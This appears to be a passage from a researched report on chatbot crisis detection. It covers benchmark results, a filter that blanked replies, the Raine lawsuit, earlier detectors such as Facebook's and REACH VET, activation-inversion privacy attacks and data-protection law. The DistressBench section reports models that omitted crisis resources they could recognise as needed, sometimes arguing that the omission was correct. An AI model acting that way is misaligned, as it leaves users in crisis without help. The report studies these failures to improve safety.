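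Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT Health and didn't test the crisis banner. Their criticism doesn't explain why the banner disappeared, because the man's message had the same format with and without the laboratory results. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected to the study on similar grounds, saying that people normally use ChatGPT Health over several turns, in which they can answer follow-up questions. OpenAI also said it was still improving the system before a wider release.

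### Recognising a crisis but giving incomplete help

The TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. The study, by the AI data company Scale AI, found fewer outright failures to refer than this summary suggests.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's messages. Each conversation came with a list of about ten things a good reply should do, drafted by a language model and revised by a clinician. A panel of three LLM judges checked the chatbot's final reply against the list. On a sample, the panel agreed well with clinicians (average kappa 0.73).

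The models met every requirement for recognising the crisis in 36,337 of about 53,500 final replies. Of those replies, 35.3% left out at least one specific resource or safety step that the clinician wanted. That share ranged from 16% for the best model to 70% for the worst.

An incomplete reply could still tell the user to call a crisis line, so the researchers examined 200 of the incomplete cases. They counted any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person as a route to human help. The last column estimates how common the failure was among all recognised crises by multiplying each share by 35.3%.

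| Failure | Share of incomplete cases | Estimated share of recognised crises |
|---|---|---|
| No route to human help in the final reply | 18% | 6% |
| No route adequate for the level of risk | 8% | 3% |
| No route at any point in the conversation | 5.5% | 2% |

The chatbots therefore gave most of these users some route to help, but it was often generic or incomplete. In 25 of the 120 sampled multi-turn conversations, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of its final reply. A user who had already seen it might not need it again, but someone who had become more desperate might.

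The 35.3% figure also excludes about a third of the replies because they failed at least one requirement for recognising the crisis. Some of those chatbots had probably missed the danger. Others may have expressed concern without naming the problem, and the clinicians disagreed about whether that counts as recognition.

Another experiment suggests that the models could often identify what was missing from their replies. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models one of their own incomplete replies beside a reply that met the requirement, and asked which was better. They then stated the requirement and asked which reply met it. Weighted by importance, 85% of the failures were on requirements where the model could identify the reply that met them but hadn't preferred it. Models sometimes generated arguments that leaving out the resource was the right choice. The experiment can't show whether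 the models or the clinicians were right. The models' preferences also depended partly on reply length.

A more sensitive detector would do little about failures like these if it only alerted the chatbot to a crisis it had already recognised. A banner could help more, because it gives the user a helpline number whatever the chatbot writes. But it couldn't respond to the details of the conversation, for example by asking a user who has stockpiled medicine to move it out of reach.

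Models seem to do worse when users ask for help with a task than when they talk about their distress. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes tests by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Leading models were much less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar requests, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. The user in the earlier landlord example could get a well-written note without being asked about their safety.

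#### A filter that silenced the chatbot

Rein and colleagues also came across a filter that blocked replies to some distressed users. In their tests, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%). The blank replies usually arrived within about three seconds, far faster than normal replies, and 46 conversations produced a blank reply on every attempt.

| Type of conversation | Blank final replies |
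|---|---|
| Escalating agitation | 34% |
| Distress triggered by trauma | 21% |
| Uncontrolled anger | 15% |
| Psychosis | 13% |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.8% |
| Suicide planning and preparation | 0.8% |
| Non-suicidal self-injury | 0% |

The filter seemed to respond far more to agitation than to suicide risk. But across all subjects, it did blank 17.8% of the conversations in which the user was planning some kind of harm.

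The researchers used the model through an intermediary service and couldn't tell whether that service or Anthropic ran the filter. People who use the Claude app may never encounter the filter. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers used through the same service, answered all of the blocked conversations.

Blocking a reply also prevents the chatbot from catching crises that the detector missed, which it did very well in the Ash audit. Operators that rely on this backup should therefore check how their other filters affect crisis conversations.

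### The lawsuit over flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger, flagging 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%.

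According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI never stopped the conversations, although it had the technology to stop them or send them for human review. The company allegedly used that technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not for conversations about self-harm. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* claims strict product liability and negligence. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the amended complaint also accuses OpenAI of relaxing its self-harm safeguards in the months before the teen's death.

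OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company called the death a tragedy and said Raine had told ChatGPT that his recurring suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that people he reached out to had ignored his cries for help.

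These claims come from opposing sides in a lawsuit, but both could be true. OpenAI's systems may have flagged 377 messages while ChatGPT suggested outside help more than 100 times. If both figures are right, the systems detected signs of risk many times, and the dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI should have done more than have the chatbot repeat its advice. Another suggestion to talk to someone may do little for a user who believes everyone has already ignored him.

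The alleged scores also show why an operator should count each user's flags as well as judge each message. A single message that scores above 90% could be a joke or a line of fiction. Twenty-three such messages from one account could still be fiction, but they would justify a trained reviewer reading the conversations. OpenAI has since introduced parental alerts and Trusted Contact, which both include human review.

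## What earlier crisis detection has shown

Chatbot operators have published little about what happens to people after they are flagged. Social media companies, schools, crisis lines and health services began using software to find people at risk years before chatbot operators did, and some have counted false alarms, waiting times, suicide attempts or deaths. The most thoroughly studied programme, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), changed the care that flagged patients received, but no study has found that it reduced suicides.

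| System | What it reads | Who acts on a flag | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Posts, live videos and comments | Company reviewers, sometimes emergency services | Number of emergency referrals |
| School monitoring | Pupils' documents, emails, chats and searches | School staff, sometimes police | Alerts, false alarms, county suicide rates |
| Crisis Text Line | A texter's first few messages | Volunteer counsellors | Accuracy, waiting times |
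| REACH VET (the VA's programme) | Health records | Coordinators and clinicians | Care received, attempts, deaths |
| Emergency department detector | Nurses' triage notes | Public health researchers | Accuracy |

### Facebook

Facebook users could already report worrying posts, and trained reviewers could then offer the writer support. But many suicidal posts went unreported, or friends reported them too late. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes how the company automated the search for these posts.

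Facebook started with a list of keywords chosen with experts, but the list also matched jokes about having too much homework. Its engineers then trained a classifier that broke each post into short runs of words and gave more weight to those that were more common in suicidal posts. A second classifier did the same for the comments. A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, combined the two scores with other facts such as the time of day.

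Facebook's engineers later added neural networks, including one trained on comments on posts that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person help. Friends of people in imminent danger tended to write comments like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew comments like "I'm here for you". Chatbot conversations have no comments from friends, so a chatbot detector can't use one of Facebook's most useful signals.

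Another of Facebook's methods would transfer more easily to chatbots. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, credits the team's breakthrough to a better set of harmless examples. The engineers first used ordinary Facebook posts, but the classifier raised too many false alarms for the reviewers. The engineers then used posts that users had reported out of concern but reviewers had judged harmless, including many of the homework jokes. A chatbot operator with human reviewers could use the conversations they dismiss to retrain its detector.

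Reviewers check every post that the software flags. If they think the writer is at risk, Facebook shows the writer helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If they think the danger is imminent, Facebook may call local emergency services to check on the person. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), Facebook reported more than 100 of these wellness checks in a month. A year later its head of safety said there had been 3,500 reports in twelve months, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). That figure excluded Europe, where Facebook had not deployed the system.

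The head of safety cited the increase as a sign that the technology was working well, but referrals would also rise if Facebook lowered its threshold or if reviewers became more cautious. None of these accounts reports how many people were in danger or what happened to them after the check. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law review article, warns that flags like these could lead to needless confinement, violent encounters with police and a higher risk of suicide. Facebook's published counts don't show whether those harms occurred. The company, now called Meta, still runs automated detection on Facebook and Instagram and still alerts emergency services, according to its *Suicide prevention* page.

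### Schools

Many American schools monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices, using products such as Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Lightspeed Alert and Bark. These products scan emails, shared documents, chats and web searches for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and other problems, and alert staff when they find any. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021) reports that Bark alone covered more than 5 million children in over 2,600 districts.

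Companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from individual districts. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press. Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

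The Lawrence alerts also covered subjects such as nudity and violence, so they don't show how precise the detection was for suicide risk alone. The false alarms from homework are still relevant to chatbots, because pupils use chatbots for the same essays.

In a Colorado district described by EdTech Magazine (2025), the software raises about 2,000 alerts a week. Suicide flags rose sharply when classes were reading *Romeo and Juliet*. Several hundred alerts a week need follow-up, and some have led staff to goodbye notes in documents that pupils had not shared with anyone. The district hired a full-time technician to review every alert, which allows an average of 72 seconds per alert in a 40-hour week.

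Other districts rely on existing staff to handle alerts. A counselling director in Missouri said alerts took up about a quarter of his working hours and a third of other counsellors' time, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024). The counsellors could have spent that time with pupils who had asked for help, and nobody appears to have measured how much support those pupils missed as a result.

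#### What happened to flagged pupils

Some alerts lead only to a conversation. In one year, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the total, in a school district in Vancouver, Washington, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. A counsellor there said that even a false alarm let her get to know a pupil she might not have met. A chatbot operator usually can't follow up this way because it has no staff who know the user or can meet them in person.

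Some alerts lead to involuntary hospitalisation, a much more forceful response. Officers in Polk County, Florida, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 such cases, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye's figures don't show how many of those pupils were in danger or whether hospitalisation helped them. A lawyer quoted in the article said that many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging.

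In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged her joke about killing Mexicans. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a jail cell. State law required schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. This case concerned a threat rather than self-harm, but it shows that a detector's maker may have little control over what others do with its flags.

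#### Suicide rates

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (2025) compared 65 counties that had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 that had not. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for demographics and region.

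The study says this is limited evidence of cause and effect. Counties whose schools kept paying for Beacon may have had more counsellors, or may have recovered differently from the pandemic. A 26% difference across a whole county also seems large for software that monitors only school accounts. Because the study compared counties rather than pupils, it can't show whether the pupils Beacon flagged got help.

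GoGuardian (2025) nevertheless cites the result as part of Beacon's "proven track record", along with an estimate that the product has kept 18,623 students from physical harm. Knowing that number would require knowing what each student would have done without the alert. According to The Independent, no independent study had shown as of 2025 that school surveillance lowers suicide rates. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

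### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. It uses a detector to move the most urgent texters to the front of the queue, because sometimes more people text than the volunteers can answer.

The first version of Crisis Text Line's detection system, launched in 2013, looked for 50 words such as "die", "cut" and "suicide" in a texter's opening messages. According to the charity's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, it flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed "I am walking towards the bridge". The charity replaced it with a classifier trained on past conversations. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the classifier raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. The messages that only the classifier caught included one from a person who had just swallowed a whole bottle of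 ibuprofen, so this is one of the few results to include a medical emergency.

The training labels were unusually good. After each conversation, the counsellor recorded whether the texter had been at imminent risk, defined as having suicidal thoughts, a specific plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. Counsellors ask about these directly, whereas someone labelling a Reddit post has to guess at anything the writer left out.

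A later version, built from neural networks, found 86% of people at severe imminent risk, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. The charity said it could now answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. One texter wrote that they had just overdosed on lithium. The system moved the message to the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the person within an hour.

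During the surge in texts after the 2016 US presidential election, high-risk texters waited an average of 39 seconds. The charity's accounts put the surge at four times the usual volume (Caring Magazine) or eight times (*Data Philosophy*). Neither account gives an estimate of how long these texters would have waited without the ranking. Stanford HAI reports that a similar system, Crisis Message Detector 1, cut patients' waits from 10 hours to under 10 minutes.

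Shorter waits benefit someone who has taken an overdose, even though none of these accounts measured deaths or injuries. False alarms do little harm here, since a texter wrongly ranked as urgent gets a counsellor sooner and everyone else waits slightly longer. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* reports that waits fell for other texters too, because counsellors no longer had to read the whole queue to decide whom to answer first.

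A detector could shorten the wait for a human reviewer, though not for the chatbot's reply, which is already immediate. If 300 flagged conversations are waiting and reviewers handle 60 an hour, the last person in a first-come queue waits five hours. Ranking the queue by risk would let reviewers reach the most urgent cases within minutes.

### REACH VET

REACH VET, which the VA launched nationally in 2017, predicts suicide from health records rather than from patients' messages or posts. Each month, a model scores patients using 61 variables, such as recent suicide attempts, diagnoses, prescriptions and emergency visits, and flags the highest-scoring 0.1% at each VA facility. A coordinator notifies each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and offers extra help such as a safety plan.

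One reason for using records is that many people don't disclose suicidal thoughts. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that when the VA screened patients with a standard question about such thoughts, 72% of the suicides were among those who had screened negative. A detector that reads chatbot conversations could also miss people who hide their thoughts, although some users tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else.

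#### Accuracy

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the REACH VET model to records from five months of 2018 and checked what happened in the next 30 days. The table gives monthly averages for about 6.3 million patients, of whom the model flagged 6,276.

| Outcome within 30 days | All patients | Flagged patients | Precision | Share of cases missed |
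|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.05% | 98.1% |
| Suicide or attempt | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

The flagged patients died by suicide at about 19 times the rate of the others, but only about one in 1,850 did so within the month. Some of the misses are due to the programme's size, since it flags so few patients that any realistic model would probably miss most of those who attempt suicide. There are still far more flags than suicides, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 2.8% for deaths. Such low precision is acceptable only because the response to a flag is a call from a clinician.

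#### Care and suicide attempts

Measuring whether REACH VET helps is difficult because the model selects people at an especially bad time, and many would improve anyway. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two comparisons. The researchers ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find patients it would have flagged. They also followed patients who ranked just below the cut-off, both before and after the programme began. The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed from the six months before the model identified them to the six months after.

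| | Before the programme | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% of risk | −7 points | −10 points |
| Next 0.2% | −3 points | −4 points |
| Difference | −4 points | −6 points |

Attempts fell by 10 points among REACH VET patients but also by 7 points among similar patients with no programme, so a simple before-and-after study would have overstated the effect. The two comparisons reduce the estimated effect to 2 points (−6 minus −4). Adjusting for age and sex raised it to 5 points, a large change for two variables, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Clinicians paying closer attention may also have recorded attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit.

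Flagged patients also completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those with no recent safety plan, the chance of getting a new one rose by about 8 percentage points.

These results include the programme's weak first months. In March 2017, staff tried to contact only 43% of flagged patients and reached 74% of those they tried, so about 32% of flags led to a conversation. By September 2021, according to McCarthy's figures, that share had risen to about 88%. The VA raised it by getting staff to act on more flags, without replacing the model.

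#### Deaths

McCarthy and colleagues found no significant change in suicides. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) repeated the analysis with more patients and up to two years of follow-up, and again found no effect on suicides or deaths from all causes.

This is weak evidence that the programme fails to prevent suicides. At two years, the estimated suicide risk was 8% lower with REACH VET, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. The study had about 266,000 observations, and Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would have required roughly 1.4 million patients. They also suggest that the programme may work less well for some groups, such as men or people who use more lethal methods, who account for a larger share of suicide deaths than of attempts.

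Choosing different patients might help more. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard professor who refined the model, told Government Executive that applying another model to recently hospitalised veterans would find three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025). Suicide prevention coordinators told the reporter that large caseloads and small teams made it harder to engage veterans who didn't respond.

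In June 2025 the VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0. The new model adds military sexual trauma and partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it uses 650 predictors and identifies more cases. The evaluations that measured suicide attempts and deaths were all done on the old model.

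### Emergency department notes

When someone arrives at an emergency department, a nurse types a short, hurried note about why they came. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier that looks for self-harm in these notes. The classifier corrects common misspellings, counts words and short phrases, and scores each note. The researchers trained it on notes from a Melbourne hospital, then tested it on later notes from the same hospital and on notes from a regional hospital 150 km away.

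| Test notes | Number | Sensitivity | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same years as training | 79,823 | 79% | 79% | 0.99 |
| Same hospital, next four years | 329,655 | 76% | 77% | 0.99 |
| Regional hospital | 316,877 | 73% | 71% | 0.99 |

The classifier missed more cases and raised more false alarms at the regional hospital, even though AUROC stayed at 0.99 throughout. Patients there more often harmed themselves by taking medication, and nurses described it in different words. Results also changed from quarter to quarter, and sensitivity at the regional hospital fell in late 2020 and kept declining. An operator that tests a detector only once, or on only one group of users, could miss such changes.

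To fix the problem, the researchers trained a version only on the regional hospital's notes. It matched the original performance once they had added all six years of notes, which they estimate took 6,320 hours to label.

Some of the classifier's mistakes would matter more in a chatbot. It gave a probability of 0.0002 to a note about an intentional overdose because the nurse had recorded it in everyday language, as taking a lot of painkillers. Most chatbot users would describe an overdose that way. The classifier also flagged a note that said a patient with a history of self-harm had no new cuts. A modern language model would probably handle both notes better than a classifier that counts words.

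Health researchers in the state of Victoria use the system to track how common self-harm is, so missed cases and false alarms can roughly cancel out in the total. No clinician acts on its individual flags. The system is useful because hospitals' own diagnosis codes find fewer than 40% of self-harm cases. Rozova and colleagues say that treating individual patients would require near-perfect performance. The detector's 77% precision also depends on a base rate of about 1.4%. At ChatGPT's much lower rate, precision would drop to roughly 10%.

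### Finding out whether a flag helps

The VA can pass a flag to a clinician who already has the patient's records, but a chatbot operator usually has to refer the user elsewhere, most often to a helpline. The benefit of the operator's flag therefore depends partly on how well that helpline works.

Suicides among people aged 15 to 23 were 11% lower than projected in the two and a half years after the US crisis line, 988, launched, according to PBS News' *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026). The researchers also looked for other explanations, the Miami Herald reports. Suicides among Americans over 65, who are less likely to use the line, fell by only 4.5% more than expected, and suicides among young people in England did not fall. But the researchers couldn't account for social and economic changes. They also measured the effect of launching a helpline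 for everyone, and people who see its number in a chatbot's banner may be less willing to call than people who look for it themselves.

An operator could test this by randomly assigning flagged users to one of two responses, such as the usual banner or one that connects them directly to a counsellor, and comparing how many in each group reach a person. Users flagged at their worst moment will often seem better a week later whatever the chatbot does. With random assignment, the operator would avoid mistaking that improvement for an effect of the response, a problem REACH VET's evaluators had to correct for.

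Deaths would be harder to study. ChatGPT may have enough users at risk, since the earlier estimate of 1.35 million a week is close to the number of patients that Dent and colleagues say they would need. But a chatbot operator may not know users' real names, so it may be unable to match them to national death certificates as the VA can with its patients. It would probably have to rely on outcomes such as helpline calls or users' answers to follow-up questions. REACH VET improved comparable measures, including safety plans and completed appointments, without any detectable change in suicides.

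## Limiting what the detector reveals about users

An operator must keep some record of who the flagged users were in order to follow up with them. That record is sensitive even if it contains none of the conversation. Anyone with access to a log entry such as "user 48213, 9 March, 23:14, suicide risk 0.91" can see that this person may have been suicidal that night.

The entry may also be wrong. In the earlier two-stage example, about 98% of the first detector's flags were false alarms, so a log of those flags would consist mostly of false information about people's mental health.

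### What each design reads and stores

The company that runs the chatbot already has the user's messages, because the chatbot needs them to reply. Detectors differ in which extra copies they create and who else can see those copies.

| Design | What it reads | What it can leave behind | Who can see that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that keeps only a score | Activations already in the machine's memory | Score, time and account | Staff with access to the scores |
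| Classifier run by the same company | Text, on the company's own machines | Score, and any text in the classifier's logs | Staff who run the classifier |
| Classifier run by an outside vendor | Text sent to the vendor | Score, and any copy the vendor keeps | Staff at both companies |
| Human review | The flagged message and the conversation around it | The reviewer's notes and decision | Reviewers and anyone they alert |

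A probe and a classifier run by the company itself can leave identical records, because the company can delete the classifier's copy of the text after scoring it and keep only the score. Using an outside vendor involves a second company, and the user probably knows nothing about its staff, security or retention rules.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI doesn't retain eligible business customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing them. This made it harder to detect danger that builds up over several chats, because the safety systems compatible with the arrangement evaluated each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system meant to find risks across interactions without abandoning zero data retention.

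Human review reveals the most about users. OpenAI's reviewers assess the flagged message, the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time, according to the company's April 2026 account of how it handles threats of violence. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. Its notices to trusted contacts and parents contain no transcripts, but a reviewer may still have read the chat.

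### Whether probes are more private

A probe doesn't need a second copy of the text, and nobody can reconstruct a conversation from the probe's score alone. A 16-bit score has at most 65,536 possible values, so vast numbers of conversations share each one. A model's output text and its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, contain much more information, but *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) notes that no existing method can reliably recover the model's input from either. The paper's own search method did recover 139 tokens of personal information from synthetic chatbot conversations.

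Saved activations reveal much more than a score, and a developer usually has to save some to train a probe. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes an earlier proof that two different texts never produce the same full sequence of last-layer activations, so in principle the activations contain everything in the text. The paper's recovery method requires the model's weights, tokenizer and token embedding table. The operator's staff may have all of these, and anyone can download them for an open model.

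Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, showed that long medical texts can also be recovered in practice. Their attacker has the activations from one layer and a copy of the model. The attacker guesses the lists of numbers that entered the first layer, runs the guess through the model, and adjusts it until the resulting activations closely match the saved ones. Each list is then converted into the nearest token. This method failed on deep layers, so the researchers restricted the search there to combinations of a smaller set of basic patterns.

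A second kind of attacker has no copy of the weights but can run their own texts through the model and collect the activations. They use these pairs of texts and activations to train another model that translates activations back into text. This works less well if their texts are unlike the victim's.

Text classifiers that use embeddings, such as the first stage of the Ash cascade, have a similar weakness. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed short passages, each from a single embedding. They repeatedly guessed the text, embedded the guess and corrected it.

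| What the attacker has | Length of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, and the model's weights | 4,112 tokens | F1 of 0.87 for matching tokens |
| Activations and example texts, but no weights | About 1,000 tokens | F1 of 0.82 |
| One embedding, and access to the embedding model | 32 tokens | 92% of texts recovered exactly |

The first two attacks used activations for every token. A developer who saves only the last token's activations, or an average across tokens, would reveal less, but the embedding result suggests that even a single list of numbers can reveal a short message.

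Dong and colleagues also tried rounding the activations, randomly deleting some of the numbers and adding noise. None of these defences stopped recovery completely, and they couldn't block the attack that works without the model's weights unless they badly damaged the model's output. An operator who saves activations only to train a probe might be able to add more noise, because the chatbot wouldn't use the altered copy, but the probe might become less accurate.

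An operator should therefore protect saved activations as carefully as the conversations. Activations also take up much more space. In the earlier Llama 3.2 3B example, one layer's activations for a 2,000-token chat would take up around 12 megabytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for the text. Sending an outside auditor activations instead of text would offer little protection, and one of the attackers that Dong and colleagues consider is an auditor who secretly keeps the activations.

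Developers also can't easily do without the conversation text. Someone has to label the training conversations, and a probe may need retraining when the chatbot's model changes. Activations from the old model are of little use for this, so the developer has to run saved conversations through the new model or collect new ones. Simulated conversations would avoid the need to keep real ones but may not resemble what users in crisis write.

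In live use, a probe can thus be more private than a text classifier, especially a classifier run by a vendor, but it has little or no privacy advantage during development.

### What others could do with a crisis score

McKenzie and colleagues warn that using probes to detect users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation or surveillance easier. Probes need little computation, which makes them attractive for crisis detection but also adds to this risk. A company that already runs one probe could easily add others for loneliness, grief or a gambling problem, and score every message its users send. It could then offer a lonely user a more expensive subscription late at night, or give a government a list of people who seem unstable.

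Even well-meant systems can alert the wrong person. In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned Twitter for phrases such as "help me" and "need someone to talk to". People who signed up got an email when someone they followed posted one. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this and were not told that someone was monitoring them. Critics pointed out that a stalker or bully could use the app to learn when a person was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended it after nine days and later closed it permanently.

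The tweets were already public, so the app revealed no new text, but it picked out the writer's worst moments and sent them to someone the writer had not chosen. A crisis score also picks out a user's worst moments, even if nobody outside the company sees it. Unlike the app, Trusted Contact lets users choose who is alerted.

Data collected to help people in crisis can also be used commercially. Crisis Text Line, a charity whose detector moves urgent texters up the queue, shared anonymised data from its conversations with Loris, a customer service software company it had helped create and had a financial stake in. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and after heavy criticism the charity ended it within days and asked Loris to delete the data.

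Crisis Text Line defended the sharing by saying it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms. But few people in a crisis will read long terms closely. Removing names also may not be enough, because a person's account of a death in the family or an assault can identify them to anyone who knows the story.

### Purpose limits, short retention and separation

A *purpose limit* lets the operator use crisis scores only to respond to crises. It would have ruled out the Loris arrangement, and it would rule out using scores to set prices or sell subscriptions. If the limit is only an internal policy, the operator can change it later, perhaps after it is sold or when it is short of money, whereas a public commitment or a contract is harder to abandon.

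A purpose limit also doesn't bind governments. Under a policy in effect since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) releases user data to governments in response to valid legal process. It may also release data if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. A stored suicide score could therefore become evidence in a criminal case, even if the company had never planned to share it.

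Short retention reduces this risk, since nobody can leak or demand a deleted score. But retention periods often have exceptions. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, an outside summary, reports that OpenAI removes data within 30 days of a user deleting it, unless it needs the data for purposes such as security, legal obligations or dealing with policy violations. During its legal dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI stored some user data from April to September 2025 to meet legal obligations and restricted access to a small legal and security team.

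Deleting the scores does little to protect users if the company keeps the conversations, because it can run the detector on them again. Deletion can also make users less safe, because an operator that deletes every score within an hour can't notice that one account has produced 23 high-scoring messages over several months, or ask flagged users later whether the response helped. One compromise would be to keep a count of recent flags for a few weeks and delete the individual scores sooner.

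*Separation* means keeping crisis scores where the systems for advertising and personalisation can't use them. Separation matters more for chatbots that carry advertisements. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's US privacy policy of September 2026 allows personalised advertising on ChatGPT's free and Go plans, based on users' interests and advertising history. OpenAI therefore has an advertising system that crisis flags need to be kept out of, though the policy doesn't mean that OpenAI uses the flags for advertising.

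A personalisation system could infer from a user's chats that they are desperate, even if it never receives the crisis score. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists two settings for linked teenage accounts that are generally on by default. One allows OpenAI to use the teenager's conversations to improve its models, and the other lets ChatGPT personalise replies using saved memories. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries separate from ChatGPT's general memory. An operator that wants full separation would also have to keep flagged conversations out of training and advertising, which requires a record of which conversations the detector flagged.

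### The law on inferred health data

#### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about physical or mental health. The EU's highest court has interpreted this broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that the protection covers information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses a person's sexual orientation. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, it held that an online order for non-prescription medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for someone else. A suicide score linked to an account is therefore very likely to be health data, even though the score is a guess.

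A company may process health data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. Three of them could plausibly cover crisis detection:

| Exception | Difficulty for a crisis detector |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Users can refuse or withdraw it, and accepting general terms is unlikely to be enough |
| Protecting someone's life | Applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone typing to a chatbot usually can |
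| Substantial public interest | Needs a basis in EU or national law |

A company's "legitimate interests" are not on the list. OpenAI relies on them to handle a trusted contact's name and address, which are not health data, but it could not rely on them alone to handle the user's suicide flag. Facebook did not deploy its suicide detector in the EU, probably in part because of these rules.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic call to the police would probably qualify, but a helpline banner probably wouldn't. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using profiles based on health data to target advertisements, although it is less clear which chatbots count as online platforms. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so an operator should check the current wording before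 relying on any of these exceptions.

#### The United States

HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a general chatbot, so suicidal thoughts disclosed to ChatGPT lack the federal protection they would have if disclosed to a therapist. It may cover a chatbot that a hospital provides to its patients.

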